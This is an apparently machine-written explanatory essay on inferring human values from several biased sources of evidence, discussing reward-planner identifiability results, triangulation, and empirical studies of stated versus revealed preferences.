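# Combining several biased sources of evidence about what a person values

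## Sources of evidence about values, and the idea of combining them

Value learning means inferring what a person cares about from what they choose, what they say and how they react. Economists and psychologists have long done some version of this, and AI researchers now do it to build systems that act on people's behalf. In all these fields, each kind of evidence about values is misleading in its own way. One response is to combine several kinds, in the hope that their errors differ while the underlying value stays the same.

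Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, illustrate the difficulty with a woman called Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but nearly always eats cake. An algorithm that learns from her words confidently infers that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions infers just as confidently that she prefers cake. Alice may mention toast only to impress her friends, which the first algorithm doesn't account for, or she may want to start eating healthily but choose cake in moments of weakness, which the second doesn't account for. Her words and actions alone don't favor either explanation. At least one of the algorithms is wrong, and both are if she would prefer something else, such as soup.

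The same split appears in data from real people. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) cites Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that the preferences people showed in conversations with chatbots differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. The paper proposes relying less on observation and aligning AI with explicit axioms, because people are better at defining rational rules than at following them. This would mean trusting people's considered statements over the other sources of evidence, and the example of Alice's friends is a reason to hesitate before doing that.

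### Five kinds of evidence

A single lunch can supply five sources of evidence about what Alice values. She takes the cake from the counter, which is a choice. That morning she told a friend that she wants to eat better, which is a statement. A colleague asks which of two menus looks nicer, and she points to the one with the salads. This is a comparison rather than a choice, because she doesn't have to eat what she picks. Halfway through the cake she feels a twinge of regret, which is an emotional reaction. When the waiter, who knows her habits, brings a second slice without asking, she sends it back. This is a correction, because she changed the outcome of something another person did first.

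Krasheninnikov and colleagues also mention ratings, reward functions that designers write by hand, and the state of the world, which they count as evidence because people have already arranged the places they live in to suit themselves.

### Values, planners and observation models

Here, a value is what a person cares about. Nobody observes it directly, and all five sources are evidence of it. Much AI research doesn't distinguish values from the evidence for them. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79% neither define nor describe values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in. These figures are rough, because the annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The sample also grew out of citations to four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback,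 which probably tilts it toward preferences. Still, the substitution is a problem, because if "preference" just means whichever of two options a person picks, a comparison can never be mistaken or biased.

To compute with values, researchers represent them as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action. Alice's might assign five to toast and three to cake. The planner is the process, including any biases, that turns those numbers into behavior. With Alice's numbers, a flawless planner would always choose toast, but a planner biased toward tempting food would often choose cake. A flawless planner would also choose cake if the numbers were reversed.

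*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, illustrates why preferences and biases need separate names. In its example, a person bids for chocolate just after the auctioneer has mentioned a random number, and the bid shifts toward that number. Psychologists call this anchoring and count it as a bias, so the natural description is an ordinary taste for chocolate combined with a flawed planner. But a perfectly rational planner would produce the same bids if its reward function included a small pleasure in naming numbers close to ones recently heard. An observer who sees only the bids cannot choose between the two descriptions.

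Getting from behavior back to values takes an observation model: a statement of how likely each choice, answer or reaction is, given the person's values. A common one for choices, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe, treats people as noisily rational. They choose almost at random when two options are nearly equal and almost always choose the better one when the gap is large. With two options, the odds that Alice takes cake over toast are

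odds(cake : toast) = exp( k × (reward of cake − reward of toast) ),

where *k* measures how reliably she follows her own rewards.

Such a model reaches near-certainty from very little data. Suppose Alice eats cake at nine lunches out of ten and toast at the other. One hypothesis is that she likes cake enough to choose it 90% of the time, and the other is that she likes toast that much. Each slice of cake multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by nine, and the one piece of toast divides them by nine. The resulting odds are nine to the eighth power, or about 43 million, to one for cake.

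Her words can be as decisive in the other direction. If the observation model for statements is that people name what they really want 19 times out of 20, and Alice mentions toast on four separate occasions, the odds are about 130,000 to one for toast. The textbook way to combine the two sources is to multiply the likelihoods, which is valid if the sources are conditionally independent, meaning that once the value is fixed, one source's error gives no information about the other's. Here multiplying leaves cake ahead by roughly 330 to one, a lead that two more remarks about toast would erase. The conclusion therefore depends on how many lunches and conversations somebody happened to record, which is surely not the purpose of adding a second source.

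The arithmetic is correct, but the choice model leaves out weakness of will, and the statement model leaves out the wish to impress friends. A mismatch between an observation model and how the source really behaves is called misspecification. It can also have less familiar causes than temptation. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) is about the comparisons people make in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgments of their behavior. One standard model assumes that people judge an action by what an ideal agent could achieve after taking it. The paper examines what happens if they instead judge it by what they believe this particular agent can do. Its example is a choice between a short path along a cliff and a longer path well away from the edge. Someone who doubts the agent's footing may favor the long path,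 and a learner using the standard model could then wrongly infer that the person dislikes short routes.

### Why more of the same evidence does not help

Noise is random error that averages out as observations accumulate. Bias does not average out, because it pushes a source away from the true value in the same direction each time. The noisily rational model accounts only for noise, so it treats every departure from Alice's best option as a random error that was equally likely to go the other way.

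Suppose toast is really worth 20 cents more to Alice than cake, but at the counter, temptation adds 50 cents to what she would pay for cake. Her mood, hunger and the look of the bread add noise with a standard deviation of one dollar. At each lunch, an observer records how much more she would pay for toast than for cake, and then averages the results. The expected average is 20 − 50 = −30 cents, which favors cake.

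| Lunches observed | Expected average | 95% interval | Contains the true value (+20)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −30 cents | −92 to +32 cents | Yes |
| 1,010 | −30 cents | −36 to −24 cents | No |

After ten lunches, the observer's estimate is wrong, but its margin of error is wide enough to include the right answer. A thousand more lunches shrink the margin tenfold but leave the 50-cent error unchanged, so the observer becomes confident in a wrong answer.

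Psychologists draw a related distinction between reliability and validity. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as the agreement between two attempts by methods as different as possible. Repeating one method can show how noisy it is, but only a different method that does not share its consistent errors can reveal them. Campbell and Fiske add that independence is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between reliability and validity.

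### Triangulation, from surveying to value learning

The usual name for this strategy, triangulation, comes from land surveying. A surveyor who cannot reach a distant point measures the angle to it from each end of a baseline of known length, then uses trigonometry to calculate the point's position. Gemma Frisius proposed the method for map-making in 1533. In 1615 Willebrord Snell used a chain of triangles to measure the distance between two Dutch towns about 72 miles apart, and his result was 3.5% too short.

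Social scientists borrowed the word "triangulation" in the 1950s and 1960s. Campbell and Fiske quote the philosopher Herbert Feigl, who in 1958 wrote of abstract concepts that scientists fix by "triangulation in logical space". Webb, Campbell and colleagues (1966) turned the phrase into practical advice in *Unobtrusive Measures*. They objected that social science relied almost entirely on interviews and questionnaires, which shape the attitudes they measure and reach only people willing to cooperate. They proposed keeping the interview and adding measures with different weaknesses. One investigator estimated whisky drinking in an officially dry town by counting empty bottles in the trash. At a Chicago museum, the floor tiles around an exhibit of hatching chicks wore out every six weeks, while tiles elsewhere lasted for years, which gave a measure of the exhibit's popularity without questioning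 visitors. Webb and colleagues also thought a method should count for less if it carries a lot of irrelevant variation or shares a source of bias with the others.

The term "triangulation", borrowed from surveying, makes combining these sources sound a little more reliable than it is. A surveyor knows where both ends of the baseline are, and a single bearing is only incomplete, whereas an interview or a bottle count gives a whole answer that is off by an unknown amount. Two bearings also cross somewhere even when one of the instruments is inaccurate, so a crossing point is not in itself evidence of accuracy.

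### A learner with two channels

In value learning, one of the clearest statements of the idea is Sammy Martin's comment on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020). Armstrong explains a person's actions by their beliefs, preferences and biases, and defines bias as the way the person's selection of actions differs from that of an unboundedly rational maximizer of expected preference. Observing behavior is not enough to separate the three, so a learner also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples ("the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias") would be enough, because they would let the learner make sense of everything humans have written on the subject. In the pessimistic scenario, a few examples would not be enough, because some biases resemble preferences more closely than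 they resemble other biases.

Martin proposed supplementing observations of a person's behavior with a second channel, a record of which actions the person approves of when an AI system takes or proposes them. Both channels depend on the same beliefs and preferences, but an "action selector" produces the behavior and an "approval selector" produces the approval. Any difference between the channels must therefore come from bias rather than preferences. Martin's example is impatience. People discount the future more heavily in what they do than in what they say they want, so a learner that sees both can attribute the extra discounting to bias. If people approved of exactly what they did, the second channel would improve accuracy but would not remove bias. As a first experiment, Martin suggested training one system on people's behavior and another on their approval to see whether the two act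 differently.

In the lunch example, suppose Alice's approvals overstate her liking for toast by 40 cents because she wants to look sensible. Her choices average −30 cents and her approvals +60. Since the value is the same in both channels, the 90-cent gap must be bias. But the gap would be the same if either channel were accurate and the other were off by 90 cents. Subtracting one channel from the other cancels the value, which is the quantity the learner is trying to estimate. It also cancels any bias the two channels share. If a magazine has persuaded Alice that avocado is healthier than it is, she may both eat more toast and approve of it more, and the comparison will not reveal this.

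Martin seems to have expected something of the kind. In the comment, Martin described approval as less biased than action, "or at least differently" biased, and granted that the learner would still need labels and explicit information about what counts as a bias. Martin thought it might need far fewer of them, but left the amount as an empirical question. Martin also thought the method would help somewhat in the pessimistic scenario, unless preferences and beliefs shift between the channels more than biases do. Armstrong raises a problem with the labels in *Normative assumptions*, which is that a database in which people have marked which human statements are lies is itself a collection of human statements. The same is true of a list of biases.

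Combining sources takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to settle what extra sources can achieve in principle, given a proof by Armstrong and a co-author that behavior alone cannot separate preferences from biases. The second is to examine the errors in choices, statements, comparisons, emotional reactions and corrections, and to find which errors occur together. It is then possible to say which errors must be independent for a combination to work, and to test whether they are. A source that passes can be used to correct another, or several can be combined into a single reward function. Cases like Alice's, in which the sources still conflict, need separate treatment. It is reasonable to ask how much agreement among sources can establish only after those cases have been addressed.

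## Why adding sources does not remove the need for assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has nothing left to learn about how a person behaves. The observer knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation that could arise. What remains is to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. Any planner *p* and reward function *R* will fit, as long as the planner turns that reward function into exactly the observed policy π:

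p(R) = π.

### Any reward function fits any behavior

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Suppose someone claims that Alice, who nearly always eats cake, cares only about soup. The claim is consistent with every recorded lunch if her planner produces those same choices regardless of what she wants.

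Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Doubling all of a person's rewards does not change which actions are best, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Two reward functions can also lead to the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another, so an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational person in enough environments. The ambiguity between rewards and planners is worse because watching an irrational person in more environments may not remove it.

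How much damage could the wrong reward function do? Armstrong and Mindermann take their answer from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied AI systems that see only a distorted version of the true reward. The measure is regret, the gap between the reward a system earns and the most it could have earned. For any policy π that the system follows, the largest regret over all possible reward functions satisfies

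max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function).

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the mirror world replaces each reward *r* with 1 − *r* and adjusts the distortion so that the system receives the same data in both. The system therefore acts the same way in both, and its rewards in the two worlds always add up to the same total. Suppose an assistant orders Alice's next 100 lunches. In one world she values cake at 1 and toast at 0, and in the mirror world the reverse. Ordering cake every time earns 100 in the first world and 0 in the second. Alternating earns 50 in each, so the assistant's worst-case regret is 50, and no other plan can do better. This bound covers only the worst case and doesn't depend on how likely the mirror world is. Most people would call that world very unlikely,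 but that judgment doesn't come from the data.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

A planner that ignores what a person wants looks contrived, and scientists normally prefer simple explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference would work here. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of an object. They constructed three absurd pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy, which they call degenerate.

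One pair combines an indifferent planner, which always outputs the observed policy, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. Another combines a greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to each action the person actually takes and 0 to all others. On this account, Alice eats cake because eating cake gives her the highest reward at that moment. The last pair combines an anti-greedy planner, which takes whatever action has the lowest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives −1 to the person's actual actions and 0 to all others.

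A construction similar to the greedy pair works for people who choose partly at random. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an analyst can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If Alice takes cake 90% of the time and toast otherwise, cake gets a reward of log 0.9 and toast gets log 0.1. With *k* = 1, the noisily rational model then gives odds of exactly nine to one for cake, which fits her behavior perfectly, but the reward function only restates that behavior.

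The degenerate pairs are also about as simple as any explanation can be. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of that program plus a few lines. This argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as "take the maximum" and "reverse the sign" are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single character, but they would already have to know the true pair to do so.

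Ruling out the three degenerate pairs by hand would still leave a fourth problem. Take the correct planner and reward function, whatever they are, and reverse both. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward function what *p* would do with its negative. Two reversals cancel, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The reversed pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and is incompetent in exactly the way needed to hide it. Its description is longer than the original's by at most one reversal. Even this difference may matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every additional bit, so ten bits would make the shorter one about a thousand times as likely. But reversing the reversed pair gives back the original, so the true pair is not guaranteed to be the shorter one, and which is shorter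 depends on the programming language.

The final step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker because it rests on a conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse, is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. They need this to conclude that a search for simplicity would go wrong. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for instance that irrelevant numbers affect bids for chocolate more than bids for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person when a question is rephrased. Centuries of attempts have not produced a simple recipe for deriving a person's values from their behavior.

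These points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. Human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it might use real wants and a flawed planner. In that case, a search for the shortest explanation would find the reasonable pair before any degenerate one. Nobody has ruled this out, but nobody has found such a program either. The sign-flipped pair would be a serious problem even if the conjecture were false.

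Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting computing time as well as program length doesn't penalize the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but not a pair whose planner is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest.

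### Several sources are one larger policy

So far the argument has concerned a single stream of behavior. Statements, ratings and facial expressions are also behavior, and some process with its own biases produces them. They therefore don't offer a way around the argument, even though they appear to be reports about values rather than products of them.

Researchers have published parts of this extension. Armstrong wrote in 2020 that the result still holds when a learner also has everything people have written and the policies of all other humans. The learner can treat the texts as "speech acts", which people produce for their effect and not because they are true, as a dishonest politician does with speeches. Everitt and colleagues observed that, without further assumptions, a system with several feedback channels cannot distinguish accurate channels from ones that are all distorted consistently.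 The general version below, which covers choices, statements, comparisons, emotional reactions and corrections together, is an inference from these results and not a published theorem.

Define an action as everything Alice does at a given moment, including what she picks, what she says and how her face moves. Each source has its own planner, and together they make up one large planner:

P(R) = ( p₁(R), p₂(R), …, pₙ(R) ).

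The output is a single policy with more detailed actions, so the first theorem applies unchanged. Any reward function fits all the sources at once, given suitable planners. The sign flip also carries over, because replacing *R* with −*R* and every planner *pᵢ* with −*pᵢ* leaves the data from every source unchanged. The correlations between sources are therefore unchanged too, so Alice's choices, words and reactions agree just as strongly under the reversed explanation.

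In the table, all four explanations fit a day when Alice takes cake, says she wants toast, and looks regretful afterward.

| Explanation | What Alice values | How the behavior comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Toast 5, cake 3 | Temptation distorts her choice, while her words and regret follow her values |
| Sign-flipped | Toast −5, cake −3 | Every source reverses her values and then works as in the row above |
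| Indifferent | Toast 0, cake 0 | Every source produces its usual output whatever she values |
| Greedy | 1 each for taking cake, saying "toast" and looking regretful | Every source maximizes its immediate reward |

Evidence about the algorithm in a person's head falls outside the argument, because it is not behavior. It may separate explanations that behavior cannot, but it also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and be inferring from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might see whether it used the cards or her opponent's manner. But they would have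 to assume which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent his manner, because the parts of a brain are not labeled.

### What a shared reward function rules out

Unlike the theorem, triangulation requires a single reward function over outcomes to explain every source. Suppose the only outcomes that count are the meals Alice ends up eating. The greedy explanation in the table then fails because it needs separate rewards for taking cake and for saying "toast", and a reward function over meals cannot include the second. If that function ranks cake first, Alice, as a greedy planner, has no reason to ask for toast. The anti-greedy explanation fails for the same reason.

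This gain comes from the conflict between the sources. With only the person's choices as evidence, we could not have ruled out a reward function that assigns 1 to cake and 0 to toast.

But the gain depends on what counts as an outcome. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward for actions can always be rewritten as a reward for states of the world, if the states are described in enough detail. Once "Alice has just said the word toast" counts as an outcome, the greedy explanation is allowed again. Excluding it means deciding in advance that Alice doesn't care about what she says for its own sake. That is plausible for lunch orders but much less so for promises, which many people think they should keep even when nothing else depends on it. The requirement of a shared reward function is therefore a normative assumption, which may be a good one but which Alice's behavior cannot confirm.

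The indifferent planner meets the requirement because a reward of zero for every meal is a single reward function over outcomes. Excluding it requires the further assumption that what people do depends at least partly on what they value. The sign-flipped pair also satisfies this assumption, since its planners respond to values, but in reverse.

A prior, such as a strong initial belief that people would rather eat than starve, can count against the reversed pair, but it is itself an assumption, and updating it on the evidence may add no support. The essay *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that the rule for updating contains almost the whole problem. In the case of the sign flip, an observer who considers every planner exactly as likely as its reverse will find the evidence equally probable under *R* and −*R*. If that observer begins with odds of 100 to one in favor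 of *R*, the odds will still be 100 to one after a lifetime of data.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated people moving around small grids looking for rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. A neural network had to learn both the planner and the rewards from thousands of grids. The rewards belonged to squares rather than moves, so the network could not explain behavior by assigning a reward to each move it saw. It also assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid. Shah and colleagues explain that these conditions still permit the sign flip, so they also assumed that people are close to rational. They built in this assumption by first training the network to imitate simulated agents that planned perfectly.

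The researchers scored the result by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the true reward this earned. The average over twelve kinds of simulated people was 86.4% of the maximum with the assumption and 2.6% without it. Yet the network without the assumption predicted behavior better. On new grids, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network with the assumption, and it also did better on the short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted planners. Accurate prediction therefore does not show that a system has found the right values. A different assumption worked about equally well. When the researchers gave the network the true rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids, it scored 89.5%.

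The experiment used simulations with many tasks and one source, and most of the simulated people really were close to rational, so it doesn't establish that the same assumption would work as well for real people. It does show that a rough assumption can be enough, since the network did well even with simulated people who planned badly in systematic ways.

### When extra sources do add information

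This is consistent with published results in which combining sources helps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats each source as a fixed function from reward functions to data. The ambiguity of a source is the set of reward functions that would produce the same data. The paper proves that if neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other, combining them leaves strictly less ambiguity than either does alone.

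Suppose Alice ranks toast, soup and cake, with no ties. She chooses her favorite from the full menu and always sends back her least favorite. Three dishes can be ranked in six ways. Either source alone leaves two possible rankings, and together they leave one. But this works only because the example specifies how her choices and corrections depend on her ranking. If she might be sending back her favorite to save money, the dish she sends back no longer identifies her least favorite. Skalse and colleagues assume a particular link between reward and data, and acknowledge that real human behavior rarely matches it exactly. They also found that most common sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so observing people in several environments may help more than adding another kind of feedback.

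Intervening can also help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly picks among options that either pay off or don't. Suppose one option pays off half the time, and the user notices 90% of its successes but mistakes 30% of its failures for successes. The user then perceives success 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60% of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option pays off 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart.

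Biechy and colleagues found a test for confirmation bias, in which people explain away failures more readily the more they already believe in an option. The observer makes the option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently convinced biased user keeps choosing it. The observer can calculate in advance how many failures the test needs.

The test succeeds because the model allows only two kinds of user, both of whom care about payoffs. Someone who simply enjoys the option would also keep choosing it, and the observer would wrongly diagnose a bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already includes what a person would do under any intervention, so an intervention reveals more of the policy without showing how to divide it. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about personal records. If two possible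 worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, any method that relies on the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive grows. An observer could separate the two worlds with interventions, justified restrictions on which worlds are possible, or direct declarations of preference known to be reliable.

### Whether more sources mean fewer assumptions

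Everyone in this debate accepts that some normative assumptions are necessary. Armstrong and Sammy Martin, who proposed learning from actions and approval together, disagree about how much extra sources can reduce the number of assumptions needed.

Armstrong first argues that asking people which human statements are biased is circular. *Normative assumptions* adds that using different people as judges only assesses one group's biases with another's. A larger library doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong's 2020 post quotes a line attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A sensible reader asks whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through and how war has changed since, rather than taking the line as a direct measurement of human preferences. Answering those questions already requires an understanding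 of what preferences and biases are. A learner without that understanding can tell only that a human wrote the sentence. Greater intelligence wouldn't help it, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrongly labelled pictures.

A few labeled examples would supply that understanding in Armstrong's optimistic scenario, but not in the pessimistic one, where the categories overlap and group dissimilar things together. Armstrong's example of overlap is the moral preference for purity, which uses some of the same mental processes as disgust. Hindsight bias and racial bias, by contrast, seem to have little in common except that people call both biases. With categories like these, each new label helps only with similar cases, and the learner makes large errors on cases unlike the labeled ones.

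The best argument for Martin's side is that a single assumption about how sources relate can replace many labels. Everitt and colleagues, for example, prove that if at most *q* observers are faulty and all the others report the truth, a system can use a majority vote to learn the true reward of anything that more than 2*q* observers report on. With *q* = 1, three observers are enough. They had faulty sensors in mind, and suggest that human irrationality may need different assumptions. But suppose we judge 100 meals by Alice's choices, statements and emotional reactions, and at most one of these sources is ever wrong. A majority vote would then be right about all 100 meals without any labels. With a single source of unknown accuracy, somebody might have to label every meal separately.

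Armstrong's circularity argument shows that some assumptions will always be needed, because no amount of human testimony can establish that human testimony is reliable. It doesn't show that adding sources leaves the number of assumptions unchanged. *Normative assumptions* concedes that some ways of asking people are better than others, and suggests teaching an AI system to recognize the main human emotions before it interprets people's answers. The argument from tangled categories would limit how far more sources could reduce the number of assumptions, but it rests on a handful of examples, and how often biases resemble preferences is an empirical question. People can judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which is some reason to think that a workable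 set exists.

Martin is right that extra sources can reduce the number of assumptions, but their number is a poor measure of how much an observer takes for granted. The rule behind the two-channel proposal, that any difference between actions and approval must be bias, is only one assumption, but it applies to every difference that will ever appear. The better argument for extra sources is that they make weaker assumptions sufficient. An observer with three sources can assume that at most one is wrong, which is easier to believe than that a particular source is right, but is useless with only one source. This weaker assumption can still be false. If Alice's statements and her regret both come from a wish to look sensible, two of the three sources are wrong together, and a majority vote will repeat their error for every meal it affects.

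## How each source errs, and which errors are shared

How often two of Alice's sources are wrong together depends on what causes their errors. Nobody can observe a value directly, so researchers studying these causes can't measure how far a single source departs from it. They can measure only the gap between two sources, and then they have to decide which one to trust. Economists who study surveys usually trust what people pay and attribute the gap to the survey, while researchers who study social media often trust what users say on reflection and attribute the gap to impulsive clicking.

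### Choices

Temptation pushes choices toward whatever is rewarding right away. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the top ten posts in the personalized feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then viewed these posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

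The personalized feed scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological one on stated preference, and its political posts scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the personalized feed, so its advantage should have been larger if people engaged only with what they valued. Anger may be part of the explanation, since the political posts that the algorithm picked expressed far more of it (0.75 standard deviations). Engagement and stated preference agreed weakly for posts as a whole, so they conflict mostly over political posts.

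That study tested an algorithm's predictions about engagement rather than what the participants did. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about their values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition and caring, and had a language model label the values that posts expressed. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each person's stated values and the values in different sets of posts.

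| Posts | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

For posts from accounts that people followed, the correlation was 0.30 in both parties. Replies differ because people often reply to argue. The evidence on this is thin because the analysis covered 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those acts were replies. But a mistake about replies could do a lot of damage, because X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The values the feed promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the values users said they held. In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

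Following, liking, reposting and replying are all choices, but they need different observation models. A learner that treats them all as approval will be roughly right about reposts but may be wrong about replies.

Inertia pushes choices toward whatever a person already has. If Alice has eaten at the same café for years, her record looks the same whether she loves the place or has never got around to trying another. Options she never considered also look like options she rejected. She may never have ordered the soup because it is on the back of the menu and she hasn't noticed it. Even deliberate choices depend on what a person sees. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them, so over time the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed.

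### Statements

People usually say they would pay more for something than they do when the money is real, an error economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same procedure for hypothetical and real payments. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payment was 1.35. The mean was 2.60, raised by a few extreme results, including one ratio above 25. The ratio also rose with the hypothetical amount, from about 1 at $10 to 1.5 at $21.50 and 2 at $32.50, so dividing every answer by the same number would not correct the error.

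Later reviews also find overstatement, but their estimates of its size differ. Kanya (2019) found a pooled ratio of 1.79 across 159 comparisons from 50 papers. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of 21% across 77 studies. The problem also extends beyond prices. In a study of retirement by Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, poor health had a larger effect on what people said they would do than on what they did.

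The reviews seem to disagree about whether letting people choose, instead of asking them for a price, reduces bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose, but Schmidt and Bijmolt found about ten percentage points more bias when researchers inferred a price from choices among products than when they asked about it directly. This may be partly because the reviews classify studies differently. A yes-or-no question about a fixed price counts as a choice in the first review and as a direct question in the second.

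The two reviews also differ on how the gap between hypothetical and real answers changes when the same people give both. The gap was smaller in the first review, which suggests that people may try to be consistent, and larger in the second. If people do adjust one answer to fit the other, the two will agree for a reason unrelated to what they value.

All three reviews use real payments as the benchmark, and Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that these are unbiased. That assumption seems reasonable for a pint of strawberries but less so for cake at a counter. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) note that statements may reveal more than choices when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts those choices.

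People who want to look good shift their statements toward whatever the listener approves of, so the direction of the error depends on the audience. Alice might praise toast to her health-conscious friends and cake to a baker. The Twitter study offers weak evidence that this effect was not strong there. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, hostility toward the user's own political side fell, but hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Users anxious to seem fair-minded would presumably have asked for less of both. The evidence is weak because many people may see nothing embarrassing in hostility toward their opponents.

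### Comparisons and ratings

How people compare two options depends on what they are asked about them. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave 2,699 people pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 with 7.5 hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 with six. The researchers asked which option would make them happier and which they would choose. Most respondents answered both questions, and their answers matched 83% of the time on average.

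The mismatches were systematic. Among patients in a Denver waiting room, 12% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would choose the one with more money, while only 1% gave the opposite answers. If carelessness had caused the mismatches, the two groups should have been about the same size. The mismatches ran in the same direction in all seven scenarios that involved money. When the researchers offered an apple or an orange as a check on their method, only 5% of answers conflicted, with no clear direction.

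This could be a framing effect, in which the word "choose" draws attention to salaries. But people may also care about things other than happiness. Even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness, the effects people expected on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status all helped to explain their choices. If so, the happiness question accurately measures only part of what people value. A learner that treated happiness as all that people value would still underestimate how much they want money, and collecting more answers would not correct the error.

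Surface features can bias comparisons too. When Alice points to the menu with the salads, she may be responding to the photographs. Comparisons also don't show how good the options are in absolute terms. If both menus are awful, the most she can say is that neither is better.

Ratings do show how good an option is, which is one reason *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains simulated robots on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. But people use the scale differently, so Alice's "neutral" may be a colleague's "good". A person's standards also drift. Suppose Alice rates a sandwich "good" in January, spends a month eating at better places, and rates an identical sandwich "neutral" in February. A learner that assumes her labels have fixed meanings will infer that the sandwich got worse or that her tastes changed.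 If she compares two sandwiches on the same day, she applies the same standard to both, so it doesn't affect which one she prefers.

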